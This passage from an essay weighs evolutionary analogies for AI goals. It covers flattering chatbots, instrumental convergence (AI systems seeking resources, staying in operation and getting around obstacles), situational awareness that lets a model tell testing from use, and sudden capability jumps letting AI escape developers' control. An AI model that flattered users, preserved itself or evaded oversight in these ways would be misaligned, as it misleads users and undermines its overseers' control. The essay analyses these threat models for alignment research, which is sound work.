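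One reason for the exceptions is that the networks in most of these studies share a design and training data, and probably a bias towards the same simple functions. Bacteria in parallel flasks also share an ancestor and an environment, but they can adapt only after mutations occur. A better test of universality would change both the design and the data. Kapoor and colleagues found corresponding layers in convolutional networks of different designs, but those networks had learned from the same images.

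Very little of this evidence concerns goals. Refusing a request and exploiting a reward come closest, but a model could do either for many reasons. A direct test would repeat the same training many times, then put each model in situations where two possible goals would lead to different actions. Brown and Young tested agents in mazes with such choices, but trained only one agent on each training sequence.

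The number of runs matters because an unusual goal might appear in only a few of them. If one run in ten produced it, there would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that none of five runs had it, and a researcher would need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which pretraining a model of 7 billion weights took about 15,000 hours of computing on a single chip, so 29 runs would take about 435,000 hours. Repeating only the fine-tuning would take much less computing, but in Chang and colleagues' own experiment it would have missed most of the variation in which requests the models refused.

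## What alignment researchers infer from evolution

Alignment researchers have drawn different conclusions from evolution. Some expect an AI's goals to be unpredictable, some expect certain dangerous traits to appear whatever its goals are, and some think that nobody can understand a model without knowing its training history. Others think evolution is a poor guide to AI.

### Ice cream and the goals of AI systems

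In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, imagine aliens who watch our ancestors a million years ago and try to predict what modern humans will like to eat. Natural selection favoured animals that ate energy-rich food, so the aliens might guess jet fuel. If they studied taste buds and digestion, they might guess raw bear fat with honey and flakes of salt, which is richer in sugar, fat and salt than ice cream. They would not guess ice cream, which people like less once it melts, although its nutritional value stays the same. They also would not guess sucralose, a sweetener that the body digests poorly.

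The argument from this example to AI runs as follows:

1. Natural selection and gradient descent both adjust a mind according to its outward behaviour and the results, whatever the reasons for the behaviour.
2. Many different inner drives would produce the behaviour that training rewards.
3. A more intelligent system can find or create options that never came up in training, and its drives may then lead it somewhere new.
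4. Developers therefore cannot predict what a powerful AI will want, and it is very unlikely to be what they intended.

Experiments support the claim that different drives can fit the same training. One example is the agent that ran to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay on the book's website, gives the example of chatbots, which have learned to flatter users. Users' ratings don't distinguish between helping people and getting them to say they were helped. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these chatbots to a squirrel that hoards nuts by instinct, without knowing that winter is coming.

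But they also say that theorists had predicted such behaviour for decades, which counts against the claim that nobody can foresee what an AI will want. The aliens' second guess was partly right too, since people do like sweet, fatty and salty food. Drives may be predictable in broad outline but not in detail, though Brown and Young's maze agents, whose preferences mostly followed a simple score, suggest that simple systems can be predictable in some detail.

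Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a roughly correct prediction is not enough. They hold that most things a mind could prefer do not involve people leading happy lives, so a powerful AI with slightly wrong goals could still be a disaster. That may be true, but the history of human taste gives no evidence that an AI's goals must match ours that closely.

The comparison between evolution and training is also open to question. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to natural selection because developers reward behaviour without knowing what produces it. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, argues that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding. A breeder can select against an unwanted trait, but only after noticing it, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's worst preferences to stay hidden until it is capable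 enough to act on them.

Evolution and language model training also differ in the order of learning. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winter before any of them could understand it, and evolution attached pleasure to sweetness because no ancestral brain had a concept of nutrition. A language model learns a great deal about helpfulness from text before developers train it to be helpful, so that later training might attach a goal to the concept itself. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI can predict what friendly people say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. Their objection shows that a model can have the concept without the motive, but it doesn't show that later training will fail to connect the two.

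*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the book for offering parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. Misdirected goals have appeared in real experiments, so the criticism is fairer when applied to the claim that they get worse as abilities grow, which has less evidence behind it. Soares used human evolution to illustrate that claim on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he said that an AI that departs slightly from what its developers want while it is weak may depart much further once it is more capable.

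### What one history can show

The book's claims about rerunning evolution vary in strength. Yudkowsky and Soares write that evolution "might" produce radically different tastes if it began again with slightly different apes, and that training an AI twice might also give different results. They are surer about sexual selection, the process that gave peacocks their tails, and say without qualification that rerunning it in very similar circumstances would give wildly different results. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on the book's website, they say that evolution would almost certainly not repeat its results if it ran twice from about the level of a jellyfish.

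These claims concern different experiments. Starting with slightly different apes would test for contingency, while training the same AI twice would mostly test for chance. A rerun from jellyfish would leave more than 500 million years for differences to build up. Yudkowsky and Soares are most confident about evolution and least confident about training, and their confidence about evolution does not justify equal confidence about training.

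Human evolution cannot supply the missing confidence, because it is a single run from a single starting point. It shows that a search process can produce minds whose drives depart from what the process selected for, but not how often that would happen. Suppose someone considers every probability of such a departure from 0 to 1 equally plausible before looking at the human case. After one run in which it happened, there is still a 25 per cent chance that the true probability is below one-half.

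A single run is even less informative about how goals would vary across runs. The usual estimate of variance from *n* runs divides by *n* − 1, so it is undefined when *n* is 1. If humans had evolved ten times and liked ice cream every time, the one history we observe would look the same.

Wherever biologists look, other animals also act on rough substitutes for reproductive success. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent, and a squirrel may never recover most of the nuts it hides. This is some evidence that the human case is typical, at least for minds that cannot understand what selection favours. But these species don't show what would happen if human evolution were repeated, because they began with different ancestors and adapted to different ways of life. Lions kill other lions' cubs and people disapprove of infanticide,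 but that difference could come from ancestry, way of life or chance.

Some drives recur across animals, including hunger and fear of predators, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny this. In one of their fables, love of one's children is a more likely product of evolution than a sense of humour. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they trace friendship to the need for allies in a tribe and romantic love to our ancestors' mating patterns, and argue that even curiosity did not have to take its human form.

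They also give a reason to expect gradient descent to produce different values from evolution in the same environment. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, from which a whole brain must be built. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes for real friendship were a compact way to achieve that. A full guide to when lying is safe would not have fitted in the genome. Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights directly, so it can store a huge number of separate patterns and needs the compact solution less.

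The argument is plausible, but it depends on how strongly each process favours simple solutions. Small neural networks have a strong bias towards simple functions, but nobody has measured whether that bias favours honesty in large ones. The argument also relies on a difference between evolution and training, and the more such differences matter, the less we can infer about AI from human drives. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we should expect unfamiliar complications from an unfamiliar process, rather than none. This is a good reply to anyone who infers safety from the differences, but they don't estimate how large the complications will be.

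### Different minds, same moves

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident about an AI's methods than about its goals. The chess programs Deep Blue and Stockfish choose moves in very different ways from a human grandmaster, but all three protect their queens, because giving up a queen for nothing usually loses the game. A computer scientist in 1975 could therefore have predicted that any program able to beat grandmasters would protect its queen, without knowing how it would work or when it would be built.

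The general form of this argument is called instrumental convergence. An agent with almost any ambitious goal will do better if it acquires resources, stays in operation and gets around obstacles. Because companies train AI systems to succeed at ever harder tasks, the systems that succeed will tend to do these things, even if their final goals have nothing in common. An AI's methods could therefore be highly repeatable even if its goals are highly contingent, much as fish, ichthyosaurs and dolphins evolved similar shapes from different ancestors.

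Chess makes the argument look stronger than it is elsewhere, because every player has the same objective and the rules never change. How much an agent gains from extra resources depends on its goal. A system with the goal of curing every disease could always use more money and computing power, while one with the goal of finishing a tax return by Friday soon has all it needs. Similarly, a chess player protects its queen but does not try to acquire a hundred more. The argument is therefore most convincing for systems with open-ended goals, and whether training produces such goals is part of the dispute.

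The prediction about chess applied only to programs good enough to beat grandmasters. Similarly, resource-seeking may be very likely in AI systems that can pursue long plans in the real world, but not in every system developers might build.

### What a convergent trait depends on

One suggestion in alignment research is to state explicitly what a convergent trait is contingent on. A trait *X* is contingent on an earlier feature *Y* if systems whose predecessors lacked *Y* would not develop *X*. *X* is also convergent if it tends to arise wherever *Y* is common and conditions favour it. Trees, for example, evolved many times, but only among plants with vascular tissue.

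Developers might do better to withhold the precursor of a dangerous trait than to test every model for the trait itself. Similarly, someone who wanted to prevent trees from evolving could remove any tall, woody plants they found, but missing even one would defeat the plan. Preventing vascular tissue from becoming established would work better.

The main example is situational awareness, a model's ability to tell whether it is in training or in use and to reason about itself. A tentative proposal is that this ability depends on the model learning from data produced by its own actions. If so, a model without this feedback loop would not readily develop it.

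As with trees, the answer depends on the definition. Under a broad definition, a model has situational awareness if it behaves differently in training and in use. A narrower definition requires an accurate self-model that still works in unfamiliar situations. Narrower versions of a trait tend to depend on more specific precursors, which should make them easier to prevent. Researchers would therefore look for the narrowest definition that still covers everything that could cause a catastrophe.

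The proposed precursor, the feedback loop, may not be necessary, because a model that only reads text might learn to recognise a test from descriptions of how researchers test AI systems. If it is necessary, developers already provide it whenever they use reinforcement learning. Precursors of dangerous traits may often be hard to give up because they are useful for other things, as vascular tissue is.

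The concept is also harder to apply to AI than to plants. A plant has parents, but it is less clear what counts as the ancestor of a model that shares some code with one earlier system and some data with another. Still, researchers could test the claim with an experiment that botanists can't run on vascular tissue. They could train otherwise similar models with and without the feedback loop, several times each, and see which ones develop the ability.

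### Reading a model through its history

In The Gradient, Naomi Saphra argues that researchers who look only at a finished neural network can easily make up false explanations for what they see. She compares this to how Europeans once explained the cuckoo. For centuries they believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was glad to host an honoured guest, and only an account of how the cuckoo's habits evolved made it clear that the bird was being tricked.

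She argues that training leaves behind some structures that the finished network does not need, and that these can look important to anyone who studies only the end result. Some may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because they were useful early in training and later lost their function. Others may be side effects that never had a function. She concludes that researchers should follow a structure through training before they decide what it is for.

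She gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Networks that classify images often contain neurons that respond strongly to only one kind of image, such as pictures of cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though they look like the basis of the network's success.

This is strong evidence that a prominent structure can be unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that the structure is vestigial, because a vestigial structure must once have been useful, and Saphra says only that this one might be vestigial. Finding this out also required an intervention during training. Saphra writes that causal claims require interventions, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics.

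A model's training history can also help to confirm an explanation. In language models, words that are close together grammatically have similar internal representations, and some researchers take this as evidence that the models represent the grammatical structure of sentences. But the words in "football match" might have similar representations just because they often occur together. Saphra is more confident in the grammatical explanation because models learn short-range patterns first, and then learn longer-range ones more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases. In another kind of language model, an internal structure appeared during training and the model got better at difficult grammar immediately afterwards, a sequence that researchers could not have seen from the finished model alone.

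A network's response depends on its present weights and its input, so two networks with identical weights would respond identically even if their training histories differed. Anyone who fully understood the weights could predict the response without knowing the history, so the conclusion would be wrong in its strongest form. Nobody understands the weights of a large model that well, so history is valuable in practice as a source of clues. Saphra herself says that some simple claims need no history, for example that a particular neuron responds to a particular property.

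Her argument depends less on the analogy with evolution than the argument about ice cream does. SGD need not resemble natural selection in detail, as long as both build on what is already there. The main obstacle is that companies rarely release versions of a model saved during training, and outsiders see more than one run of a large model even less often.

### The case for leaving evolution out

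Quintin Pope thinks human evolution should not be used to forecast AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he argues that an event in evolution is no guide to AI if we understand what caused it and that cause is absent from AI development. He applies this to the sudden growth of human abilities, which some researchers take as a sign that AI systems will also improve suddenly and escape their developers' control.

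He attributes the sharp rise in human abilities to culture, which began to preserve learning that had previously been lost when people died. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what people learned, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. AI training has no comparable loss of learning to prevent.

He explains the gap between human drives and reproductive success in a similar way. Evolution built a learning system whose reward signals do not include reproductive success, then left it to learn for decades without correction. He compares this to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from the resulting explosions, because none of them would fit landmines.

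Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that this standard would rule out most arguments from historical examples, since no two cases have quite the same causes. He added that if a leading carmaker really did fit landmines, that would be a reason to worry about the judgement of large companies in general. He also argued that if civilisation had developed slowly over millions of years and people cared mostly about their genetic fitness, we would surely be less worried about AI, so our actual history must be some reason for worry.

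Pope answered with a point about probability. Let *G* be the hypothesis that some general feature of search processes causes sudden jumps in ability, and let *E* be the jump in human abilities. Bayes' rule says that

odds of *G* after seeing *E* = odds of *G* before × P(*E* | *G*) / P(*E* | not *G*).

People who cite evolution as evidence assume that *E* would have been very unlikely without *G*. Pope thinks *E* was almost certain with or without *G*, because culture alone would have caused the jump. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so *E* should not change anyone's mind about *G*. For the same reason, he was not persuaded by Mowshowitz's imaginary history, which he considers close to impossible.

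The reasoning is valid, but its result depends heavily on how sure we are of the explanation. Suppose someone initially gives *G* a 20 per cent chance, and *G* would make the jump certain. If the jump was also certain without *G*, the probability of *G* stays at 20 per cent. It rises to 33 per cent if the jump had a 50 per cent chance without *G*, and to 83 per cent if the jump had only a 5 per cent chance. Scholars still disagree about why human culture took off, so it is hard to justify assuming that the jump was exactly as likely without *G* as with it.

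Mowshowitz then conceded part of the point. If the jump was bound to happen for known reasons, he wrote, people should discuss those reasons instead of citing the jump. He thinks people cite evolution because the reasons are not obvious to most of them. By then the two mainly disagreed about which causes operate in AI training, a question researchers can answer better with evidence from training than with evidence from evolution.

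Mowshowitz and Pope also drew opposite lessons from Pope's view that modern people are new training runs on new data. Mowshowitz found this alarming because it means that a system's eventual values depend heavily on the details of its training. Pope could not see where else those values would come from. If they come from the training data and conditions, developers can influence them by changing those.

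### What reruns of training would decide

These positions lead to different expectations about repeated training. Pope expects a model's values to come mainly from its data. He thinks replacing one training algorithm with another would have little effect on how nice a language model is, so new seeds should have little effect either. Yudkowsky and Soares think the goals might differ every time, but would expect every sufficiently capable model to seek resources and get around obstacles. Saphra expects some small early events to set a run on a course it cannot recover from, although she has also seen early events that did not matter.

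In the safety-training study by Chang and colleagues, the pretraining text and chance differences between pretraining runs both had large effects on refusals, so the results do not clearly support either extreme. None of the models was capable enough to test the prediction about resources.

Even a direct test of goals would leave part of the dispute open, because a result can be repeatable without being predictable in advance. If twenty runs all produced the same unintended goal, Yudkowsky and Soares would be right that developers did not get what they trained for, but developers who detected the goal in one run could expect it in the next. The goals might also vary from run to run and all be harmless.

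The value of intervening early depends on path dependence within a run. Suppose that an intervention halfway through training gives a model the intended goal with probability *q*, and that this goal, or whatever other goal the model then has, lasts to the end with probability *s*. If it does not last, later training produces the intended goal with probability *r*, as it would have done without the intervention. The probability that the finished model has the intended goal is

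*sq* + (1 − *s*)*r*,

so the intervention adds *s*(*q* − *r*). With *q* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.5, it adds 36 percentage points if *s* is 0.9, but only 4 points if *s* is 0.1.

High path dependence thus makes early corrections more valuable and early mistakes more harmful. It may also make the size of a correction important. Hebbar and Hubinger describe a possible case in which models fall into distinct groups early in training, and further training pulls each model back towards the centre of its group. A small correction would then fade, while a large enough one would move the model permanently into another group.

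Developers also have to recognise what needs correcting. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that harmful preferences look harmless in a weak model, high path dependence would preserve those preferences while developers saw no reason to correct them in time. Conversely, a structure that developers install early could become vestigial, in Saphra's sense, and survive to the end of training without still influencing what the model does. Developers would therefore need to check its function as well as its presence.

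If path dependence is low, developers would have to change whatever determines the final result, such as the data, the objective or the design of the network. This matters most for convergent traits. If developers removed situational awareness halfway through training but left its causes in place, later training would probably produce it again. Withholding a precursor could still prevent the trait, but only if developers withheld it for the whole run.
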